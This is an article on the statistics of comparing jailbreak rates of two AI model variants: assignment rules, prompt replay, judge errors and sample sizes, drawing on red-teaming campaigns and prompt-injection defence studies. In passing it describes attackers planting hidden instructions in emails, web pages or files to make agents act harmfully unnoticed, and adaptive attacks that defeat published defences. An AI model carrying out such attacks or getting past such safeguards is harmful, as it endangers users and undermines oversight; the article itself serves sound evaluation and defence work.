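# Assigning red-team prompts to two model variants with balanced sequential designs

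## Comparing the jailbreak rates of two model variants

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out what harmful behaviour an attacker could get from it. A jailbreak is an attack prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to produce a response its developer has forbidden. The jailbreak rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attack prompts judged to have produced such a response. Developers use it to compare two versions of a model, or one model behind two sets of safeguards. In either case, we call the two variants A and B.

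When people or programs attack live, their prompts arrive one at a time, and each often has to go to only one variant. The simplest way to choose is to flip a coin. Patients also enrol in clinical trials one by one, and statisticians have devised rules that use earlier assignments to place the next patient so that the two groups stay similar. Balanced assignment of prompts could likewise make the estimated difference between A and B less noisy. No published red-teaming study appears to have tried it, so the argument for it relies on theory, simulations from other fields and data from red-teaming campaigns.

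### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

A comparison that Anthropic published in January 2026 shows how little even a very large red-teaming campaign can settle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems of constitutional classifiers, which are models that monitor the traffic to and from a language model and block dangerous exchanges, here about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, while the newer one evaluated each output together with its input. Red-teamers working for bounties tried to get eight forbidden questions answered. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight and each of those answers scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

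The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The older system's rate was 0.0187 per thousand queries, about 2.1 times the newer system's rate of 0.0089.

For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio of two rates is roughly the square root of one over the first count plus one over the second, here √(1/13 + 1/2) = 0.76. The usual 95% interval around the observed ratio of 2.1 therefore runs from about 0.5 to about 9, so the older system could be anywhere from half as easy to nine times as easy to break as the newer one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of 2, and exact methods for small counts give an even higher upper limit. If each system received the same number of queries, detecting a true ratio of 2.1 with 80% probability would take about 44 vulnerabilities in the older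 system and 21 in the newer one, which at these rates would require about 2.3 million queries per system.

The newer system guarded Claude Opus 4 and the older one Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues do not believe this difference affects the comparison substantially, because earlier work had found the classifiers to be the main determinant of robustness. They may be right, but even with more queries, the counts alone could not separate the classifier's effect from the model's.

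The paper reports a rate per query because the two systems received unequal effort. Dividing by queries is a fair correction only if discoveries rise in proportion to queries, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Four attacks on the older system answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the red-teamers' own estimates, while the only such attack on the newer system took 100 hours. The newer system also had the shorter campaign. If much of an attacker's early work is groundwork, a shorter campaign will find fewer vulnerabilities per query regardless of the system's strength. The query count also depends on how often the classifier refuses, because Anthropic counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. If a classifier refuses less, some users can fall below that threshold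 and their queries are no longer counted.

The same paper reports 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries for a third system and 1 in 198,000 for a fourth, but by then Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such comparisons are meaningful. They treat an observed jailbreak rate as an estimate of a population quantity: the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated distribution of harmful goals, stated conditions and a stated criterion of success. Two observed rates can then be meaningfully compared only if the two population quantities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own quantity. In their example, a trial fails the first requirement, however many patients it enrolls, because it compares three-year survival under the old treatment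 with two-year survival under the new one.

Splitting one stream of prompts at random between A and B meets much of the first requirement, because both variants then face the same attackers with the same goals in the same weeks. It does not correct errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak. If the judge mistakes long, evasive answers for compliance and B produces more of them, B's measured jailbreak rate will be too high relative to A's under any assignment rule.

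In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions and measured what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars each, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Differences that large hardly need statistical analysis, but two variants of one model will usually differ much less.

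### Current jailbreak rates

Anthropic's vulnerabilities are rare partly because each has to work on most of a set of questions. Breaks of a single response are far more common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests models and runs jailbreaking competitions, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In early December 2026 its figures for three newly released models were:

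| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In the company's competition of 16 to 27 November, the jailbreak rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. A realistic comparison of two variants therefore involves rates of a few per cent that differ by perhaps one or two percentage points.

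A team also wants a variant to comply with harmless requests, which the jailbreak rate doesn't measure. A variant that refused every request would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with compliance on harmless ones. The discussion below covers only refusals of harmful requests.

### The error of the estimate

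Suppose *T* prompts arrive, numbered *t* = 1 to *T*. Each has two potential outcomes: *y*<sub>t</sub>(A), which is 1 if the prompt would jailbreak A and 0 if it would not, and *y*<sub>t</sub>(B), defined likewise for B. The team sees only the outcome for the variant that received the prompt. Models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The potential outcomes therefore refer to the one occasion on which the prompt arrived. The set-up also requires that sending one prompt to A does not affect the outcomes of other prompts. Attackers who learn as they go can violate this requirement.

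The quantity of interest is the true difference for these prompts, the average of *y*<sub>t</sub>(A) − *y*<sub>t</sub>(B), written τ.

A covariate is anything the team knows about a prompt or its author before assigning the prompt, such as the harm category, the attack technique or the author's past success. Past success may be quite informative. In one set of figures from Gray Swan, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers had ever broken a model, though some of the others may have tried only briefly.

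Under coin-flip assignment each prompt goes to A or B with probability one half, independently of everything else, covariates included. Write *z*<sub>t</sub> = +1 if prompt *t* goes to A and −1 if it goes to B. The inverse-probability estimate divides each observed outcome by the probability of the assignment that revealed it, here 0.5, and subtracts the total for B from the total for A:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t \text{ sent to } A}\frac{y_t}{0.5} - \sum_{t \text{ sent to } B}\frac{y_t}{0.5}\right) = \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t} z_t\, y_t$$

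Dividing by 0.5 doubles each outcome, so that every observed prompt stands in for one that the variant never received.

To find the error, write the observed outcome in terms of both potential outcomes:

$$y_t = \frac{y_t(A)+y_t(B)}{2} + z_t\,\frac{y_t(A)-y_t(B)}{2}$$

Setting *z*<sub>t</sub> to +1 leaves *y*<sub>t</sub>(A), and setting it to −1 leaves *y*<sub>t</sub>(B). Now multiply by *z*<sub>t</sub>. Its square is always 1, so the second term loses its sign and becomes half the true difference for that prompt. Summing over all prompts and multiplying by 2/*T* turns those second terms into exactly τ, and what remains is the error:

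$$\hat\tau - \tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_t\,\bigl(y_t(A)+y_t(B)\bigr)$$

*Online Balanced Experimental Design* (Arbour, Dimmery and colleagues, 2022) states a more general form of this identity that allows unequal assignment probabilities. *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared version of the identity to analyse every kind of experimental design.

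The identity contains the *sum* of a prompt's two potential outcomes, not their difference. A prompt that would fail against both variants therefore adds nothing to the error, whichever variant receives it. A prompt that would break both adds the most, even though the variants do not differ on it. The estimate is accurate when the prompts sent to A and those sent to B are about equally dangerous in total. Since each *z*<sub>t</sub> averages zero under coin flips, the error averages zero too. This also holds for any other rule that gives each prompt an even chance overall of going to either variant, provided the prompts do not depend on earlier assignments. Such a rule can use covariates to predict which prompts are dangerous and divide those evenly between the variants.

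Coin flips also leave the two groups with unequal numbers of prompts, which adds error to the inverse-probability estimate. Suppose there are 100 prompts and every one would break both variants, so the true difference is zero. If 55 prompts go to A and 45 to B, the estimate is 55/50 − 45/50, or 20 percentage points, entirely because of the unequal split. In general, unequal group sizes contribute *s*(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>)/*T* to the error, where *s* is the average of *y*<sub>t</sub>(A) + *y*<sub>t</sub>(B) over all prompts, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of prompts each variant received.

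The difference in observed rates, which statisticians call the difference in means, avoids this. It divides A's breaks by the number of prompts A received, does the same for B, and subtracts. In the extreme case it gives 100% − 100% = 0. The two estimates are identical when the groups are the same size, so a team can also solve the problem at the design stage by forcing equal groups. Harshaw and colleagues recommend this whenever the outcomes are known to be positive, and breaks are scored 0 or 1, so they are never negative. Forcing equal groups raises the mean squared error only slightly, by a factor of *T*/(*T* − 1) in the worst case.

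### A running example

Suppose one in five prompts is strong, perhaps because it uses a technique that has worked before, and the team can recognise strong prompts as they arrive.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Chance of breaking A | Chance of breaking B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Other | 80% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 4.8% | 3.4% |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the other two, which for A is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. Both overall rates fall within the range that Gray Swan reports, and A's jailbreak rate is 1.4 percentage points higher. Strong prompts account for more than four-fifths of the jailbreaks on each variant.

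How many prompts does a team need to detect that difference with coin flips? The error identity concerns the prompts that happened to arrive. A team normally wants to know about future attacks as well, and the arriving prompts are only a sample of those, so the calculation has to include the variation from sampling. With *T*/2 prompts on each variant, the variance of the difference in observed rates is

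$$\frac{2\,(0.048 \times 0.952 + 0.034 \times 0.966)}{T} = \frac{0.157}{T}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. The comparison therefore needs 2.8² × 0.157 / 0.014², or about 6,280 prompts, half of them for each variant.

At that size the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and the test compares about 151 breaks of A with 107 of B. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.25 points and the chance of detecting the difference only about one in five. The inverse-probability estimate would need about 270 more prompts than the difference in observed rates, a small increase because breaks are rare. If both jailbreak rates were near 50%, it would need twice as many prompts as the difference in observed rates.

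The identity also gives the error that an unlucky split can cause. About 1,256 of the 6,280 prompts are strong, and coin flips will typically give one variant about 35 more of them than the other. A strong prompt's two potential outcomes sum to 0.35 on average, so 35 extra strong prompts on A raise the inverse-probability estimate by 35 × 0.35 / 6,280, or about 0.2 percentage points. This error is a seventh of the true difference, and it comes from a feature the team could see before assigning any of those prompts.

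Lower harm rates require more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with the same power and a two-sided test, requires 4,670 prompts per variant. The formula above agrees to within ten prompts. Widely used benchmarks are much smaller. For the same fall, the paper gives a power of 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. None of the eight test suites it examined reached 80%. At a rate of 8%, half of them had enough prompts. The paper also notes that a suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's harm rate. These calculations treat the two variants' results as independent samples, but a benchmark is a stored list, so a team could replay every prompt on both variants.

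## When a prompt can be sent to only one variant

A team that can store its prompts may not need an assignment rule. It can instead replay them, sending each one to both A and B and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The two groups then match on every property of the prompts, including those nobody measured. An assignment rule can deliberately balance only the covariates the team has recorded.

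### How much replay saves

Replay reveals both potential outcomes of a prompt, each from a freshly sampled response. Let *d* be the difference between them. It is +1 if the prompt breaks only A, −1 if it breaks only B, and 0 if it breaks both or neither. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2C$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two jailbreak rates. *C* is the covariance, the share of prompts that break both variants minus the share that would do so if breaks of A and breaks of B were unrelated.

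In the running example, 0.2 × 20% × 15% + 0.8 × 1% × 0.5%, or 0.60% of prompts, break both variants. If the breaks were independent, the share would be 4.8% × 3.4%, or 0.16%. The covariance is therefore 0.0044, and the variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.0697. Detecting the true difference of 1.4 percentage points with 80% power takes 2.8² × 0.0697 / 0.014², or about 2,790 prompts. Each prompt goes to both variants, so the test requires about 5,580 model calls.

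Assigning prompts by coin flip took 6,280 prompts and as many calls, so replay saves more than half of the prompts but only 11% of the calls. Most of the saving in prompts comes from using each one twice. Matching adds little here because even a strong prompt succeeds against A only one time in five, so a success against A is weak evidence about whether the same prompt will succeed against B. Replay is most attractive when skilled people write the prompts and model calls are cheap.

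The 2,790 figure assumes that all strong prompts are equally strong. If half of them had twice the stated chance of success and the other half had none, the overall jailbreak rates would stay the same, but about 2,310 prompts would suffice. Replay benefits from such differences even if no one has identified them. At the extreme, where every prompt that breaks B also breaks A, about 550 prompts would be enough.

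Measured gains from pairing are larger on ordinary benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of accuracy tests. A paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts per model than a test that treats the two models' results as independent, and the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39. In the running example, the ratio is only 1.13. Two models tend to get the same benchmark questions right, whereas jailbreaks that succeed a few per cent of the time depend heavily on chance.

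The gain from pairing also varies with the task. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured changes in models' accuracy when images were distorted. Pairing cut the variance to about a third of its unpaired value under digital corruptions, but only to 0.87 on one of the harder sets. The benefit almost vanished in the most extreme condition, where accuracy on the distorted images hardly varied. The same would happen with a variant that red-team prompts almost never break, because its outcomes would vary too little for matching to help much.

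A team can reduce noise by sampling several responses to each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that resampling answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per question in the paired test lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

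In the running example, collecting ten responses to each prompt from each variant would reduce the number of prompts needed from 2,790 to about 290. The number of calls would stay near 5,800, so this helps only when prompts are the scarce resource. The result would also depend on only about 58 strong prompts, which may represent future attacks poorly.

The number of prompts on which the variants disagree matters more than the total. Of the 2,790 prompts, about 117 would break only A and 78 only B. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these disagreements and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance. With far fewer disagreements, a team should use the exact version of the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the normal approximation fail in small evaluations, including paired ones.

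These calculations all assume that prompts are independent. Prompts that share an author or a template provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and replay does not change that. When Kotawala allowed for questions clustering by subject on another leaderboard, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, up from four. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes paired standard errors that account for such clusters.

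### Where replay fails

Replay is fair only if the attacker would have written the same prompt for either variant. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack static if nobody adjusts it to the target's responses, and dynamic if the attacker repeatedly queries the target and adapts. A scripted second message still counts as static because it doesn't depend on the model's reply.

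In a live conversation, the attacker's later messages respond to what the variant said. If A refuses and the attacker rephrases, replaying the conversation on B would put the rephrased message after a refusal B might never have given. The team can replay the opening message on B, but many attacks succeed only in later messages.

Production traffic raises the same problem because a user sees only one reply. A developer could make a second call in the background to send the user's first message to the other variant, but the user's later messages would respond only to the variant whose replies they saw.

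The most serious difficulty arises when an attacker has tuned a prompt against one variant, because on the other variant that prompt is only a transfer attack, meaning one developed against a different target. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *Render Before Reading*. They tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model sees it, so the model with the defence and the model without it are in effect two variants.

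On one benchmark, an automated attacker that learned from responses broke the unprotected Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 92.9% of trials. The same attacks broke the protected version in 14.3% of trials, but when the attacker trained directly against that version, it succeeded in 56.1%. Replaying the first set of attacks would therefore have overstated the benefit of the defence by more than 40 percentage points. Transferred attacks can also succeed more often than direct ones. With another automated attacker on a second benchmark, attacks transferred to the protected GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for attacks developed directly against it.

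Public collections of attacks can mislead even more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, whose reported attack success rates had mostly been near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against one defence rose from 2% with stored attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, and against two others it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human red-teamers collectively succeeded in all of them.

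Part of that gap reflects effort, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets. But if A has none of these defences and B has one, replaying old attacks would make B look far safer, while a determined attacker would notice little difference.

Reusing stored successful attacks introduces a further bias. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks from a large competition run by Gray Swan and reran them on every model. Many failed even against the model they had originally broken. Comparing A's recorded successes with a fresh run on B would therefore favour B, so a team should rerun stored attacks on both.

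The source of the attacks also matters. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. The ranking of the models also differed from the live competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest to break. On the stored attacks, it did better than Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier.

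A team whose attacks are single messages or scripts, written without feedback from either variant, should send each one to both variants and doesn't need an assignment rule. To measure how well the variants withstand people who adapt their attacks to the replies, the team needs live attacks, each of which can go to only one variant.

### How red-teaming campaigns allocate attacks

Gray Swan's competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, let attackers choose their targets. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They tried to plant instructions in emails, web pages or code files that would make an AI agent do something harmful, usually without revealing it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

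The platform gave each participant a different set of random names for the models and listed them alphabetically, with the first selected by default. This made each participant's default target effectively random and prevented anyone from picking a model by reputation. Participants could switch models whenever they liked, and the models received unequal numbers of attempts. Opus 4.5, for example, received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19,600.

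Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's success rate and its number of attackers, which was between 130 and 160 for most models. This suggests that unequal numbers of attackers did not distort the comparison. It is weaker evidence that differences in attackers' skill did not, because a few prolific participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and attackers could use what they learned from one model on the next.

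Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, about a quarter of the total, and 8,648 of those succeeded. The published rate divides these successes by all attempts, so a successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure. If attackers recognise or submit successes more readily on one model than on another, the comparison will be biased. A team routing prompts between two variants can avoid this by judging every response.

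Zhang and colleagues hired seven experts for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. For each attempt, the experts freely chose a task, an injection goal and whether to attack the protected or the unprotected version, and they saw the model's response and actions. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked at least once. The team then replayed those 386 on both versions of four models and counted a combination of task and goal as broken if any of those attacks succeeded.

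| Model | Broken without the defence | Broken with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Pooling the attacks means that each version is tested against every attack the experts found, including those they wrote for the other version. The result still depends on how the experts divided their time, because the pool cannot include attacks that nobody looked for. The percentages are also based on only 42 combinations, and for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 the apparent benefit of the defence is a difference of one combination each.

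FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only static attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 of them, 1,000 by randomly combining known components and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. They ran all 1,500 on every model with the same 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five domains. If an attack succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set.

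The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks included 385 and 231, respectively. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because nobody had tuned the attacks to a particular model, replaying them was a fair test of resistance to them. However, only the first stage exposes every model to the same attacks, so it is the stage to use for estimating a difference in jailbreak rates. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because of cost and describe their standard as a minimum.

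In none of these campaigns, nor apparently in any other published one, did a balancing rule decide which model would receive an arriving prompt.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues call their two requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing, and a common way to fail it is to count successes differently. In one study they criticise, one attack method got a single response per harmful request, while the other got 392 and needed only one success. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the second method would look far stronger even if it were no better.

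They demonstrated the effect on Llama 2 7B with 160 requests and no jailbreak technique. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, which makes responses more varied, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with a similar judge had reported 31% from one response per request.

The competition and the expert study above also differ in the number of attempts behind each result. Dziemian and colleagues' 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a rate per attempt, while Zhang and colleagues' 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 without the defence is the share of tasks that at least one of 386 strategies broke, so the two figures cannot show which model is weaker. When single prompts are randomly assigned and each gets one response, every result for either variant comes from one attempt.

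The first of two requirements for measurement validity is that the prompts ask for something forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one benchmark and found only one whose answer would clearly violate the policy in question. Complying with a prompt that asks for nothing forbidden is not a jailbreak, even though assignment can spread such prompts evenly between the variants.

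Second, the judge must recognise success equally well on both variants. If a variant's true jailbreak rate is α, its measured rate is on average

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where *s* is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches and *f* is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because its errors fall differently.

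At low jailbreak rates, false alarms do most of the damage. Take the running example and suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of A's other responses and 3% of B's:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True jailbreak rate | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Jailbreaks the judge catches | 76% | 76% |
| Other responses it wrongly flags | 1% | 3% |
| Measured jailbreak rate | 4.6% | 5.5% |

The safer variant now appears to be the weaker one. No assignment rule can fix this, because the error occurs after the prompt reaches its variant, and the error affects replay just as much. Better balance or more prompts would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

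These error rates are realistic. Timm and colleagues' judge, which combined three automated evaluators, missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labellers identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. It wrongly flagged 4 of 87 such responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 1.8% to 11.2%) and none of 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. Timm and colleagues conclude that the errors do not affect their comparison between models, which is reasonable when one model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another has none. But the same judge's errors could easily decide the result when the difference is 1.4 percentage points.

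Even if the judge has the same error rates on both variants, its errors reduce the measured difference between them. With Timm and colleagues' overall error rates, the true difference of 1.4 points would be measured as 1.0, and coin-flip assignment would need about 14,700 prompts instead of 6,280.

False alarms take little work to find when breaks are rare. In a campaign of 6,280 prompts, that judge would flag about 335 responses. People could review all of them without knowing which variant had produced each one, and removing the false alarms would reduce the number of prompts required to about 8,300. Reviewers also make mistakes. When FAR.AI's staff blindly relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, they overturned the first labeller's label in 18.

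Missed jailbreaks are harder to deal with because they are scattered among thousands of refusals. If the judge caught 60% of the jailbreaks on A and 90% of those on B, it would again rank the two variants in the wrong order, even with no false alarms. A team therefore also needs to label a sample of unflagged responses from each variant. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

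## How much variance balanced assignment can remove

For live attacks, a team can assign each prompt to a variant by coin flip or by a rule that balances covariates. The gain from balancing depends on how well the covariates predict which prompts will succeed, and a formula gives the largest gain any rule can achieve. The formula assumes that attackers are oblivious, meaning their prompts do not depend on which variant received the earlier ones, and that prompts are independent draws from one stable population.

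### The ceiling

Let *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*X*) be the probabilities that a prompt with covariates *X* breaks A and B, respectively, and let *g*(*X*) be their sum. The error of the estimate depends on the sum of each prompt's two potential outcomes, and *g*(*X*) is the best prediction of that sum from the covariates.

Morrison (2025), in *Reservoir Designs for Online Paired Experiments*, studied rules that pair an arriving unit with a similar earlier one and give it the opposite treatment. For such rules, Morrison's Proposition 1 gives the variance of the inverse-probability estimate once the covariates are known:

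$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau \mid X) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t}\left[2\sigma_A^2(X_t) + 2\sigma_B^2(X_t) + g(X_t)^2\right] - \frac{2}{T^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } (s,t)} g(X_s)\,g(X_t)$$

Here σ<sub>A</sub>²(*X*) = *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*)(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*)) is the variance of outcomes on A among prompts with the same covariates, and σ<sub>B</sub>²(*X*) is the same for B. Coin-flip assignment forms no pairs, so the second sum is zero. If every prompt has a partner with the same *g*, each pair contributes *g*² + *g*² − 2*g*² = 0, leaving only the σ² terms, which total 2/*T* times the average of σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>².

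That covers only the prompts that arrived. To draw conclusions about future attacks, the team must add the variance from sampling them, which is Var(*p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) − *p*<sub>B</sub>(*X*))/*T*. Two identities then simplify the total. The variance of *Y*(A), the outcome on A, is the average of σ<sub>A</sub>² plus the variance of *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*), and likewise for B. The variance of a difference is twice the two separate variances minus the variance of the sum. Substituting both gives

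$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{2}{T}\left[\operatorname{Var} Y(A) + \operatorname{Var} Y(B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var} g(X)\right]$$

Without its last term, this expression is the variance of the difference in observed rates when coin flips assign the prompts and the two groups are equal in size. Balancing can therefore remove at most ½ Var *g*(*X*) out of Var *Y*(A) + Var *Y*(B).

Morrison's Theorem 1 gives half this variance because it multiplies the error by √*T*, where *T* is the number of units, but uses the formula for an error multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Bai, 2022) uses the same formula for 2*n* units but multiplies the error by √*n*, which agrees with the version above.

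A cleverer assignment rule cannot reduce the variance below this limit in large samples. *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach with the same covariates. The proof covers a large class of assignment rules with a fixed assignment probability, including coin flips, matched pairs and the rules that clinical trials use.

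### Three calculations

In the running example, *g* is 0.35 for strong prompts and 0.015 for the rest. One prompt in five is strong, so Var *g* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.335², or 0.0180. The two outcome variances add up to 0.0785. Balancing removes half of Var *g*, or 0.0090, which is 11% of that sum. This reduces the number of prompts needed from 6,280 to about 5,570. For a fixed number of prompts, the standard error falls by only 6%.

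Balancing on prompt strength removes only a small part of the variance, even though strength is a very informative covariate. A strong prompt is 20 times as likely as another prompt to break A and 30 times as likely to break B. But with 6,280 prompts in two equal groups, an uneven split of the strong ones typically shifts the estimate by only 0.17 percentage points, while the standard error is 0.50. Because the variances of independent errors add, the uneven split accounts for 0.17²/0.50², or little more than a tenth, of the total variance. The rest comes mostly from chance within the strong group, where four out of five prompts fail against A.

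Judging errors reduce the gain further. With the overall error rates of the judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, balancing would remove only about 5% of the variance and reduce the number of prompts needed from 14,700 to about 14,000.

Balancing removes much more of the variance when success is common. Suppose half of the prompts break A 90% of the time and B 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% and 5% of the time. Then *g* is 1.7 in one group and 0.15 in the other, so half its variance is 0.300. The outcome variances total 0.494, and balancing removes 61% of that. Detecting the difference of 7.5 percentage points takes about 540 prompts instead of 1,380. Success rates differ between the groups by a factor of nine on A and sixteen on B. These ratios are smaller than in the running example, but the gain is more than five times as large.

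An automated red-teaming experiment shows how little balancing can achieve when success rates are low. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had eight language models write questions meant to make two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, contradict a given passage. Each attacker wrote three questions for each of 500 passages, and a majority of three judge models decided whether each answer was faithful to the passage. The success rates were similar to those in current red-teaming campaigns, although the attacks were not jailbreaks. The attackers were oblivious because they never saw the answers.

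The weakest attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time against the 8B model and 1.7% against the 70B model, while the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, succeeded 10.3% and 13.0% of the time. The differences between attackers were far too large to be chance. Still, if the two targets were variants A and B and each attacker supplied an eighth of the prompts, balancing on attacker identity would remove only 1.7% of the variance.

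Balancing on question type would help even less, removing about 0.6% of the variance, even though questions built on a false premise succeeded about twice as often as questions that tested deep comprehension. A covariate can therefore have a clear effect on success and still be almost useless for assignment. If the effects of attacker and question type are additive, balancing on both would remove a little over 2% of the variance.

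### Why low rates limit the gain

Let *m* be the highest jailbreak rate, on either variant, in any group of prompts that the covariates can distinguish. Since *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) never exceeds *m*, its square never exceeds *m* times *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*), and its variance is therefore at most *p*<sub>A</sub>(*m* − *p*<sub>A</sub>), where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the overall rate on A. The variance of a single outcome on A is *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>). The covariates can thus explain at most

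$$\frac{m-p_A}{1-p_A}$$

of it, which is less than *m* unless *m* is 100%. The same holds for B, and half the variance of *g* cannot exceed the variances of *p*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*X*) added together. The share of variance that balancing removes is therefore below the jailbreak rate of the most dangerous group of prompts that the team can recognise. If no recognisable group succeeds more than 10% of the time, balancing cannot remove even 10% of the variance.

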